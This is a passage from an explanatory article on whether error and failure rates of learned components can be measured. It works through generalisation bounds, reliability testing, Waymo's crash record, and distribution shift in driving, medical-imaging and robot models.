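err<sub>D</sub>(*f*) ≤ error on the training examples + √[(ln *N* + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*].

δ is the chance of drawing a misleading set of training examples. The ln *N* term increases the margin as the number of possible models grows, because an algorithm with more models to choose from is more likely to find one that fits the examples by luck, as the memorising papaya predictor did. With 1,000 possible models, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the margin is 0.024, so a model that errs on 1% of its training examples has a true error rate of at most 3.4%.

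The same formula is useless for a neural network. If a network has a million adjustable numbers of 32 bits each, *N* is 2 to the power of 32 million, and the margin for 10,000 examples is about 33, or 3,300%. An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so this bound gives no information. Kaindl and Kramer acknowledge that traditional bounds fail for deep networks because of their large capacity. They had hopes for newer bounds, including one based on compressing the network, but even this was orders of magnitude away from the measured error. It did tend to rank models in the right order, which helps a developer choose between them.

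Kaindl and Kramer's proposal was a vision for future work, and it also has a difficulty that better mathematics would not remove. If the bound is too high, the proposal is for developers to add training data, especially unusual cases and near misses, and try again. But adding hand-picked cases changes the training distribution, and the theorem holds only if the data in training and in use come from the same distribution. Kaindl and Kramer note this conflict and ask for care. They also suggest modelling different contexts separately, for example with one distribution for a Californian highway and another for an old Italian city.

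Most of this mathematics is unnecessary when developers test the model on a fresh test set. They have already chosen the model by then, so the term for the number of possible models disappears. The test conditions must still resemble the conditions of use.

### Splitting the inputs into cells

A group centred on the University of Liverpool has developed a method that deals with usage explicitly. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, divide all possible inputs into small cells and estimate two numbers for each. One is the probability that the next input falls in the cell, and the other is the error rate within it. The overall probability of a wrong output is then

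λ = Op<sub>1</sub> λ<sub>1</sub> + Op<sub>2</sub> λ<sub>2</sub> + … + Op<sub>m</sub> λ<sub>m</sub>,

where Op<sub>i</sub> is the usage of cell *i* and λ<sub>i</sub> its error rate.

Their main example comes from a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, in which a model has to sort points in a square into two classes, which could stand for red and green lights. They divided the square into a grid of 250 by 250 cells, making each cell slightly smaller than the smallest distance they measured between points of different classes, so that each cell should have only one correct answer. They estimated usage by smoothing the collected points into a continuous density, and estimated the error in each cell by testing the model on random points inside it.

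Images are much harder to divide into cells. An image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so halving each pixel's range would give about 10<sup>236</sup> cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a second network to compress each image into a few numbers, 8 for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs. They divided the compressed space into cells and examined only the most heavily used ones, testing the model there on images with small random changes to the pixels.

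| Data | Error on the test set | Average over cells, unweighted | Average weighted by usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.8% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| MNIST digits | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR10 photographs | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

Weighting by usage raises the average error rate in the square, because the model makes most of its mistakes near the border between the classes, where many points also lie. For the digits, it cuts the average by two thirds.

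The accuracy of the weighted figures is less clear. The method assumes that the collected data represent actual use, and if the test set does too, the ordinary test error already estimates λ. Yet for the square, the method's figure is less than a third of the test error. One likely reason is how the method treats cells that contain no data. Nobody knows the correct answer there, so Zhao and colleagues decide it by a vote among the model's own predictions. If the model is wrong throughout such a cell, the method counts its mistakes as correct.

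For the photographs, the figure is nearly three times the test error, probably because the method treats all small pixel changes as equally likely, while a real camera may rarely produce the ones that cause errors. The confidence limits also need care, because the published upper limit for the square is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate, but the published variance and formula give about 0.9%.

### An underwater vehicle and its fault tree

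*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extends the method and connects it to a safety analysis. Its main case is a simulated underwater vehicle that must keep a safe distance from the equipment it inspects, such as pipelines. A neural network identifies six kinds of object in the camera images, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the vehicle's docking cage.

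They began with a hazard and operability study, in which a team asks what would happen if each flow of information through the system were missing, late or wrong. For example, a wrong value passing from object detection to obstacle avoidance could lead to erratic navigation or a collision. They wrote such cases as chains of events and joined them into a fault tree, with the loss of a safe distance at the top and misclassification among the basic events at the bottom. Engineers can calculate the probability of the top event from the probabilities of the basic events, or they can set a tolerable probability for the top event and work out how reliable the network has to be.

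Dong and colleagues found it difficult to choose the figure at the top. They suggest the safety record of human divers and remote operators as a benchmark, but warn that the data may not exist. They are more definite about comparisons between networks. In the simulation, training the network on deliberately altered images made it more robust and improved its estimated reliability. When they tried this on a real wheeled robot that had to recognise five traffic signs, it lowered the network's average precision, a standard score for object detectors, from 0.98 to nearly 0.81. They warn that so large a loss can make the system less reliable overall.

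Dong and colleagues list seven assumptions behind their method and acknowledge that some are weak. The data may not represent real use, because developers often collect equal numbers of each kind of object so that the model learns all of them. The method also treats the errors and usage figures of different cells as independent, which they call hard to justify in practice. They doubt that any equally rigorous method could work with weaker assumptions. They also write that a model cannot cause physical harm on its own, so engineers have to study the whole system, and Leveson would agree with this.

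### Hazards per hour

Engineers do not need millions of cells to use the same idea. They can divide the situations a vehicle meets into a few contexts and write the hazard-rate formula:

hazards per hour = encounters per hour × the sum over contexts of *p*(*c*) × *e*(*c*) × *q*(*c*).

For the city vehicle, an encounter is an approach to a pedestrian in its path. The share of encounters in context *c* is *p*(*c*), and *e*(*c*) is the learned controller's error rate there, the probability that it fails to detect the pedestrian during the approach. The probability that such an error leads to the hazard, a failure to keep a safe distance, is *q*(*c*). It is less than 1 because the pedestrian may step back or a separate radar may apply the brakes.

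With invented numbers for three contexts, the calculation looks like this:

| Context | *p*(*c*) | *e*(*c*) | *p*(*c*) × *e*(*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Night | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| Rainy night | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0023 |

The average error rate is 0.0023, or 23 missed pedestrians in 10,000 encounters. If the vehicle has two encounters an hour and *q* is 0.1 in every context, the hazard rate is 2 × 0.0023 × 0.1 = 0.00046 an hour, or about one hazard in 2,200 hours of driving. Rainy nights make up 1% of the encounters but more than a fifth of the misses, so a better detector for rainy nights could help more than one would expect from the average error rate.

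The formula follows from the rules of probability, as long as the contexts do not overlap and together cover every encounter. It is also compatible with STPA, because the contexts can come from the analysts' list of unsafe control actions, and the calculation then adds a number to each entry without removing any. The formula leaves out hazards that involve no missed pedestrian, such as a vehicle that sees somebody in time but slides on ice. These hazards include Leveson's accidents in which nothing failed, and engineers would need to add terms to the formula to count them.

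Each point still in dispute concerns one part of the formula. Leveson's argument about change casts doubt on *e*(*c*), because an error rate measured before release may not hold afterwards. The number of encounters and the shares *p*(*c*) depend on where and when people use the vehicle. The sum includes only the contexts that somebody thought to list. *q*(*c*) depends on the brakes, the speed, the other safeguards and the people in the street, so engineers cannot learn it by testing the detector alone.

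## The view that rates are meaningful but too coarse to prove safety

Many software reliability specialists accept that design faults have failure probabilities, because nobody knows when the conditions that trigger them will occur. But they doubt that anyone can measure probabilities as small as critical systems need. They regard an error rate of one in a hundred as an ordinary measurement, and a claim of one failure in a billion hours as far beyond what testing can support. Like Leveson, they often advise controlling the hazard rather than relying on a low number, though they do so because there is too little evidence for the number, which they still consider meaningful.

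### How much testing a small probability needs

The best possible test result is no failures at all. Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. It then passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. Testers who want 95% confidence that the failure probability is below *p* must run enough trials that a system with failure probability *p* would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

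(1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

The approximation works for small *p* because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. To show that a pedestrian detector misses fewer than one person in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 encounters without a miss. If they allow one miss, they need about 4,700.

The rule also works with hours in place of trials. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to be so rare that nobody expects one in the life of an aircraft type, which comes to about one in a billion hours. To demonstrate that rate, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous running. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take about 340 years.

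The requirement itself is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so a much weaker requirement for each system would be hard to accept.

### Debugging and duplicate versions

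In 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered whether there was a quicker way to reach such figures. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. They calculated that engineers testing 10,000 copies should expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

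Extrapolating from debugging does not make testing short enough to be practical. In this method, testers run a program until it fails, fix the bug and repeat, then use a statistical model to predict the failure rate from the trend. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the probability of failure per input was 0.98 after the first fix and 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes. But each remaining bug is rarer than the last, and at ten inputs a second, the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear.

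Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version is wrong on one input in a million, and the errors are independent, two or more will be wrong together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Testers can measure a rate of one in a million, so they seem to get the much smaller rate with little extra testing.

Leveson and John Knight showed that this assumption of independence can be wrong. They ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that causes one team's program to fail is more likely to cause another's to fail.

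Testers may not notice this dependence. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably reveal no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed independence would estimate a system failure rate about 300 times too low.

The same problem arises if a radar unit backs up the city vehicle's pedestrian detector. Suppose the detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and engineers want to show that the radar misses fewer than one in 1,000 of the pedestrians the detector misses. By the 3/*p* rule, they need 3,000 pedestrians whom the detector has missed, and finding them would take about 3 million encounters. Testing the two devices together would take just as many. Staged tests would be quicker, but their results would apply to real traffic only if the staged misses resembled the real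 ones.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. The exception doesn't apply to an aircraft's flight controls, which receive ten or more inputs a second.

### What a clean record justifies

Littlewood and Strigini also ask what an engineer should believe after a test without failures. They use Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as a degree of belief and updates it as evidence arrives. If the engineer starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate, and the system has run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is

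*t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is therefore one in two, and the chance of a billion more is about one in a million.

An engineer with good reasons for confidence before the test could claim higher reliability, but those reasons also need evidence. Suppose a company has used the same development method on five earlier systems and all five met their targets. An engineer who began with no knowledge of the method could give the sixth only a six-in-seven probability of success. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that even if engineers built a system with the required reliability, they would not know it until the system had been in use for a very long time. Engineers can avoid this problem by designing the surroundings so that safety does not depend on software that reliable. British nuclear guidelines of the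 time did this by never assuming that safety-critical software would fail on fewer than one demand in 10,000.

Almost twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that their message still held. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but this made other doubts more important, such as whether the simulator was realistic and whether the program that checked the results was correct. They also clarified that the limit on the reliability engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence, and is not a fixed figure such as one failure in 10,000 demands, as some readers had taken them to say.

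In the same article, they respond to colleagues who want better safety practices instead of probabilities for design faults, which in their view tempt people to delude themselves. They reply that to argue one set of practices is better than another, these colleagues have to argue that it makes accidents less frequent, which is a claim about probability.

### Understanding in place of test hours

Airliners have an excellent safety record even though nobody tested their software for billions of hours. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, revised 2025) attributes this to how well engineers understand the systems they build. They work out how the system could cause harm, examine how each critical part works, and argue from the design that few or no faults remain. Testing then only has to add to confidence they already have.

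In their example, an engineer is 95% confident that a system contains no faults, and *n* hours without a failure then make another 10*n* hours without one likely. Littlewood and Strigini's formula, which starts from complete ignorance, would put the chance of those further 10*n* failure-free hours at only one in eleven. With the 95% confidence, the chance is at least 96%, even on the worst assumption about how often a faulty system would fail. Bloomfield and Rushby use this to justify introducing a system gradually. Ten thousand hours of testing might justify confidence in the 100,000 hours that a small fleet runs in its first year, and that year's experience would then do the same for a larger fleet in the next.

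But nearly all of the 96% comes from the engineer's initial judgement, because a system without faults never fails, no matter how long it runs. The method is only as reliable as that judgement, and Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that hardly anyone collects evidence on how often such judgements are right.

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that engineers can have this confidence in a learned component. Even if it handles its training examples correctly, no strong method guarantees that it will handle all similar cases correctly. Researchers have linked some groups of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider this "still some way from the understanding required for assurance". In any case, nobody can be 95% confident that a pedestrian detector has no faults once testing has revealed errors.

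They therefore recommend trusting learned components as little as possible and surrounding them with guards, which are separate mechanisms that check or override a learned component during operation. For example, a learned controller might fly an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a set block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check the aircraft's position and steer it back if it strays. The safety of the flight then depends on the navigation system, which engineers can analyse in the traditional way.

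The city vehicle is harder to guard, because a guard that protects pedestrians has to detect them, and good detection usually requires machine learning. A conventional radar with an emergency brake avoids machine learning, but it may brake too late or too often, and Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that forward collisions are only one of many hazards. They propose that a learned system drive, a second learned system with different sensors or training data keep the vehicle clear of obstacles, and the conventional brake serve as the last resort. Engineers would not need to prove the second system extremely reliable, since its job is to make emergency stops rare enough for passengers to tolerate. Designers can also make the task easier, for instance by giving a shuttle bus its own track so that it does not need sophisticated perception.

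This position combines the two sides of the dispute. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend STPA for finding hazards that arise from interactions between parts that are working correctly, but they define assurance as a justified claim that failures will stay below a numerical bound.

### Miles needed to match human drivers

Self-driving cars are a good test of the view that low failure rates cannot be measured, since they rely on learned components and their makers have now driven them very many miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles it would take to show that such cars are safe. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/*p* rule, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that. A fleet of 100 cars driving day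 and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Kalra and Paddock found that a fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate a fatality rate of this size to within 20%. If the cars were truly 20% safer than human drivers, the fleet would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it. Less severe outcomes are much easier to study because they are more common, and the failure-free distance for reported injuries was only 3.9 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety with regard to deaths by test-driving before release.

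### The injuries that Waymo's record settles

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has since driven almost exactly the distance in the RAND estimate. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to its regularly updated web page *Safety Impact*. The table compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, except that the human rate for deaths is the national one that Kalra and Paddock used. The last column applies the 3/*p* rule to the human rate.

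| Outcome | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Failure-free miles needed to match human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 0.8 million |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | Not reported separately | 275 million |

It is settled that crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags are less frequent with Waymo's cars than with human drivers. Waymo's cars had about 840 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. They had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93 for human drivers, a reduction of 93%.

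The record is also large enough to show that Waymo has fewer serious-injury and fatal crashes, counted together, than human drivers. Waymo had about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The count is small, but even the upper end of its 95% confidence interval, about 9, would be a reduction of roughly 85%.

Waymo writes that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is lower. With one death, the required distance would rise from 275 to about 435 million miles. The national rate is also an imperfect benchmark, because it includes freeways, which Waymo leaves out of its comparison.

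Peer-reviewed studies of shorter distances agree with these results. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered the first 7.1 million miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), it found 80% fewer crashes with injuries and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police. A second study covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

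An outside group, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), also examined data from about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, but the age of the cars explains little of the difference between Waymo and human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reviews a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with driver-assistance features. The comparison does not separate out impaired drivers.

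These are crash rates for the whole vehicle, so they include the effects of the brakes, the safeguards and other road users, and they count accidents in which no component failed. This makes them better evidence of safety than a perception model's score on a test set, but they do not measure how often the model is wrong.

Waymo's record supports part of the view that testing cannot prove safety. The company has shown a low rate of serious injury, even though no one has the complete understanding of its learned components that Bloomfield and Rushby ask for. But this evidence came from carrying passengers on public roads, after Waymo had decided to release the cars. Waymo describes the record as a check made after deployment. To decide whether a new version is ready, it uses a separate safety case, which is a structured argument with supporting evidence.

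How much the driving record proves also depends on how safe the cars are expected to be. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that the public may expect driverless cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. Showing even a tenfold reduction in deaths would take 2.75 billion miles without a death, or about 14 years of driving at Waymo's early 2026 pace.

### New software and new cities

The 3/*p* rule assumes that *p* stays the same throughout the test, but Waymo's record combines many versions of its software. Waymo argues that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for a reliable comparison, and that recent miles make up more of the total because the fleet has grown.

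A combined rate can still hide a bad update. If a new version had twice the usual rate of injury crashes over the last 10 million miles, the total would rise from about 182 to 189, a change too small to notice. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do, so a good record before the fix does not guarantee safety after it.

If engineers did not count the miles driven by earlier versions, each new version would need its own record. Waymo drove between 90 and 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, one version would take about four weeks to drive the 14 million miles needed to assess its rate of serious injuries, and about a year and a half to drive enough to assess its rate of deaths. A company that updates its software every few months could assess each version's rate of serious injuries, but would replace each version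 before it could assess the rate of deaths. Ignoring the earlier miles entirely is probably too strict, since most updates leave much of the system unchanged. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect.

Differences between cities raise a similar problem. Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries varies only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the rate for human drivers varies from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. A large percentage reduction in one city may therefore reflect how dangerous its human drivers are. The reduction also depends on the choice of crashes and benchmark. Waymo's figures show a larger reduction in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but IIHS, using the kinds of crashes that people report to the police, found reductions of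 35% in San Francisco and 76% in Phoenix.

There is also little data for newer cities. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious injuries in Atlanta, but it had driven only 8.6 million miles there. Human drivers would have had about two serious-injury crashes over that distance, and a fleet that was no safer would have had none about 15% of the time. None of the cities in the comparison gets much snow, so a fleet that expanded to a snowy city would have almost no record of driving in snow.

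## Whether an error rate holds when conditions change

When a fleet moves to a snowy city, its pedestrian detector still gives the same output for the same image, but it receives different images. Its error rate in a given context, *e*(*c*) in the hazard-rate formula, may therefore differ from the rate engineers measured.

Suppose the city vehicle had an error rate of 0.01 in night tests, but its true rate at night is 0.03 on the darker streets of the new city. Night encounters then contribute 0.09 × 0.03 = 0.0027 to the average error rate instead of 0.0009, which raises the average from 0.0023 to 0.0041. If nothing else changes, the vehicle has a hazard about every 1,200 hours instead of every 2,200.

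### New inputs and new right answers

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for each input stays the same. For example, streets may get darker and people may wear heavier coats, but a picture of a pedestrian still shows a pedestrian. The correct answers can also change. If a model that decides directly whether to brake is used in a new city where drivers must stop for anyone waiting at a crossing, the correct answer for a picture of someone waiting may change from "drive on" to "brake".

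Covariate shift can change an error rate even within one context, because a context covers many situations. Suppose half of the night-time tests took place on lit streets, with an error rate of 0.002, and half on unlit streets, with a rate of 0.018. The measured night-time rate is then 0.01, but in a district without street lamps the rate is 0.018. Engineers can avoid this by treating lit and unlit streets as separate contexts, but each division leaves fewer test examples per context.

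The National Academies list three causes of distribution shift. First, a system may enter conditions that its training data barely included. A model that learned stop signs from ordinary photographs has trouble with signs in harsh weather, and a robot's success at grasping objects drops sharply when the shape of its gripper changes. Second, developers often simulate scenes that are rare or too dangerous to stage, and the simulated data differ from what real sensors record. Third, rare cases, on which models tend to do worse, may become common. This changes how often each context occurs but can leave the error rate within each context unchanged.

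### An upper limit on the error in new conditions

Engineers would like to calculate the error rate in a new city from the one they measured in the old. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit for models that answer yes or no. Let *S* be the distribution that supplied the test data, *T* the distribution in use, and *H* the set of models that the training algorithm could have produced. Every model *f* in *H* satisfies

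err<sub>T</sub>(*f*) ≤ err<sub>S</sub>(*f*) + ½ *d*(*S*, *T*) + λ.

- err<sub>S</sub>(*f*) is the error rate in the test conditions.
- ½ *d*(*S*, *T*) measures how far apart the two distributions are. Any two models in *H* disagree on some share of inputs from *S* and some share of inputs from *T*. This term is the largest difference between those shares for any pair of models.
- λ is the lowest total that any single model in *H* could achieve if its error rates on *S* and *T* were added together.

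The proof compares *f* with the model *h* that achieves this lowest total. On *T*, *f* can be wrong only where *h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½ *d* higher on *T* than on *S*, and on *S* they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these rates gives the bound. If the night-time error rate is 0.01 in tests, ½ *d* is 0.015 and λ is 0.005, the rate in the new city is at most 0.03.

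Engineers already have an estimate of the first term from their tests. They can estimate the divergence *d* by collecting unlabelled images from the new city and training a second model to tell them from the old ones. The more accurately that model separates the two sets, the larger the divergence. But λ includes an error rate on *T*, so nobody can estimate it without labelled data from the new conditions.

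The paper gives the example of a spam filter trained on many people's email and then given to a new user. Suppose newsletters make up a fifth of everyone's email, and the earlier users want them but the new user considers them spam. A filter that was perfect for the earlier users is then wrong on a fifth of the new user's email. The test error is zero, and the divergence is also zero because everyone receives the same kind of email. The 20% error comes entirely from λ, and no one could detect it from unlabelled email.

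Ben-David and colleagues expect people's answers to differ little in practice. That is plausible for pedestrians, but it is an assumption about the new city, not a measurement. Later theorems have the same difficulty. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds that such bounds inevitably contain the test error and a divergence. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) shows how to remove λ, but the term that replaces it compares the right answers under the old and new conditions, so engineers would still need labels from the new conditions.

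A modest number of labels is enough to check an error rate as high as the vehicle's. In 500 night-time encounters in the new city, engineers should expect about 5 misses if the rate is still 0.01 and about 15 if it has tripled. If they treat 10 or more misses as a warning, they will get a false warning about 3% of the time and overlook a tripled rate about 7% of the time. A hundred vehicles with safety drivers, each on the road for ten hours a day, would have 500 such encounters in about three days. Finding the misses is harder. The National Academies note that a pedestrian's true path is available a few seconds after a model predicts it, but a vehicle that never registers the pedestrian has no path to compare, so someone has to review the recordings or a separate sensor has to detect the person.

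### Driving models in another city and in bad weather

Researchers measured such losses well before 2025. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a second test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on it than on the original test set. WILDS, a collection of datasets published in 2021, extended these tests to changes that occur in practice, such as moving a model from one hospital to another.

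Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, trained a driving model on recordings from Boston and tested it on other recordings from Boston and three districts of Singapore. The model plans the car's path for the next three seconds. In Boston, the planned positions were on average 0.61 metres from where the human driver went, and 0.01% of the plans would have led to a collision. In the Singapore districts, the average distance was 1.06 to 1.32 metres, and 0.10% to 0.51% of the plans would have led to a collision. The Boston collision rate is too close to zero to calculate an exact ratio, but the rate was at least several times higher in every Singapore district.

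Singapore differs from Boston in many ways at once, including the side of the road on which people drive. *Urban State Representation for Autonomous Mobility* (2026), a survey, attributes part of the accuracy that detectors lose between countries to differences in the size of objects, in sensors and in street layout. To isolate the weather, Fang and colleagues also took recorded drives and added fog, snow or a change of brightness to the images by computer. The table gives the share of plans that would have led to a collision for five of the models they tested:

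| Model | Original images | Fog | Snow | Changed brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 1.61% | 5.38% | 6.58% | 2.42% |
| UniAD | 0.29% | 0.32% | 0.97% | 0.33% |
| CoIRL-AD | 0.18% | 0.36% | 0.53% | 0.26% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.08% | 0.12% | 0.40% | 0.20% |
| DistillDrive | 0.07% | 0.12% | 0.44% | 0.12% |

Snow multiplied the collision rate by between 3 and 6, so the tripled night-time rate in the braking example is not extreme. Engineers can't apply a standard correction because the models respond too differently. The same fog more than tripled the collision rate for ST-P3 but hardly affected UniAD. An engineer who tracked only CoIRL-AD's average distance from the human driver's path would also have missed the effect of snow, because that distance rose only from 0.63 to 0.64 metres while the collision rate almost tripled.

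These models planned paths for recorded drives and never controlled a car, so they could neither compound their mistakes nor correct them. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) let seven learned drivers control a simulated car on 100 pairs of routes. The routes in each pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a change, such as a car parked at an unusual angle or a traffic cone in the next lane that the driver should ignore. Some of the changes introduce kinds of object that the models had never encountered. The share of routes completed successfully was on average 22.8% lower on the changed routes than on the unchanged ones.

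Poor vision does not explain the whole loss. One of the seven, PlanT 2.0, gets the exact positions of surrounding objects from the simulator instead of a camera, yet its success rate fell from 85% to 58%. The success rate of a hand-written, rule-based driver with the same access fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%, so the changed routes were still drivable. A learned controller's error rate can therefore change because of how it makes decisions, even if its information about the street is perfect.

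Fang and colleagues propose a method that lets a model adjust itself while driving by comparing its earlier plans with the car's actual movement. In Singapore, this removed between 8% and 46% of the added collisions. But the adjustments keep changing the model, so the error rate that engineers measured beforehand may no longer apply.

### Medical models at other hospitals

A hospital that buys a diagnostic model also needs to know whether its error rate will hold, because the hospital's scanners and patients differ from those that supplied the training data. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* tested several models on images from two outside sources, and all of them did worse than on the original data. Their AUC fell by an average of 0.12. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen malignant case higher than a randomly chosen benign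 one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a loss of 0.12 is large.

The two kinds of error need not change together. A review of X-ray and scan-reading models, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found that most still detected over 85% of diseased patients at outside hospitals, but their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell by up to 24%. The equivalent for the city vehicle would be a detector that still finds pedestrians in a new city but causes more unnecessary braking.

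Many developers never check whether performance drops when conditions change. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* reports that only 18.8% of studies tested their models on outside data, and those that did typically found lower performance.

Part of the explanation is that models learn to recognise the hospital as well as the disease. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) evaluates ten large models pretrained on microscope slides. For nine of them, researchers could predict which medical centre a slide came from with 93% to 99% accuracy from the model's internal representation alone. When the models made errors, they tended to confuse slides from the same centre. A later comparison of 20 such models found none fully robust to a change of centre.

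Two hospitals that a model can tell apart so easily are almost as different as the bound's measure allows. The divergence term is then close to 1, so the bound permits nearly any error rate, although the losses researchers measure are usually much smaller than the bound allows. As with the generalisation bounds for deep networks, engineers can learn from this bound what a safe estimate would require, but they can rarely get a usable number from it.

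Large pretrained models sometimes lose very little performance when conditions change. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* reports on a model for detecting a genetic marker of lung cancer in slides. On 1,484 slides from outside institutions, its AUC was 0.870, consistent with the result on its developers' own data. Scanning one hospital's slides on three machines gave AUCs of 0.870, 0.877 and 0.884. Results were lower at two other hospitals, 0.772 and 0.808, but each supplied fewer than 100 slides, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

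Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, compared twelve pretrained pathology models with older networks under eleven realistic disturbances. The pretrained models were consistently more robust, but size alone does not explain this, because medium-sized ones did as well as the largest. All lost accuracy when the test slides did not resemble the training slides.

### Robots with moved cameras and dimmed lights

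Robot researchers can change one condition at a time and count how often the robot still completes its task. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) does this for simulated handling tasks with seven kinds of change, including changes to lighting, instruction wording and camera position. Two recent models attempted all 10,030 altered tasks without further training. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports the results for ABot-M0, and *E0.5* (2026) reports those for the other model, which it introduced.

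| Change | ABot-M0, success rate | E0.5, success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 94.9% | 98.5% |
| Camera position | 65.7% | 84.4% |
| Robot's starting position | 60.8% | 83.7% |
| All seven kinds together | 80.0% | 88.8% |

ABot-M0 succeeds on 96.75% of the unaltered tasks, so its success rate drops by about 2 percentage points under different lighting and about 31 when the camera is moved. *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a physical robot. Dimming the room from 300 to 27 lux lowered the robot's success rate only from 98% to 92%, but turning the camera by about 13 degrees lowered it to 22%. Each figure comes from 50 trials, which is enough to establish the drop from turning the camera but not the one from dimming the room. People would probably have expected the dark room to be harder, so engineers can't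 rely on intuition to decide which changes need a new test.

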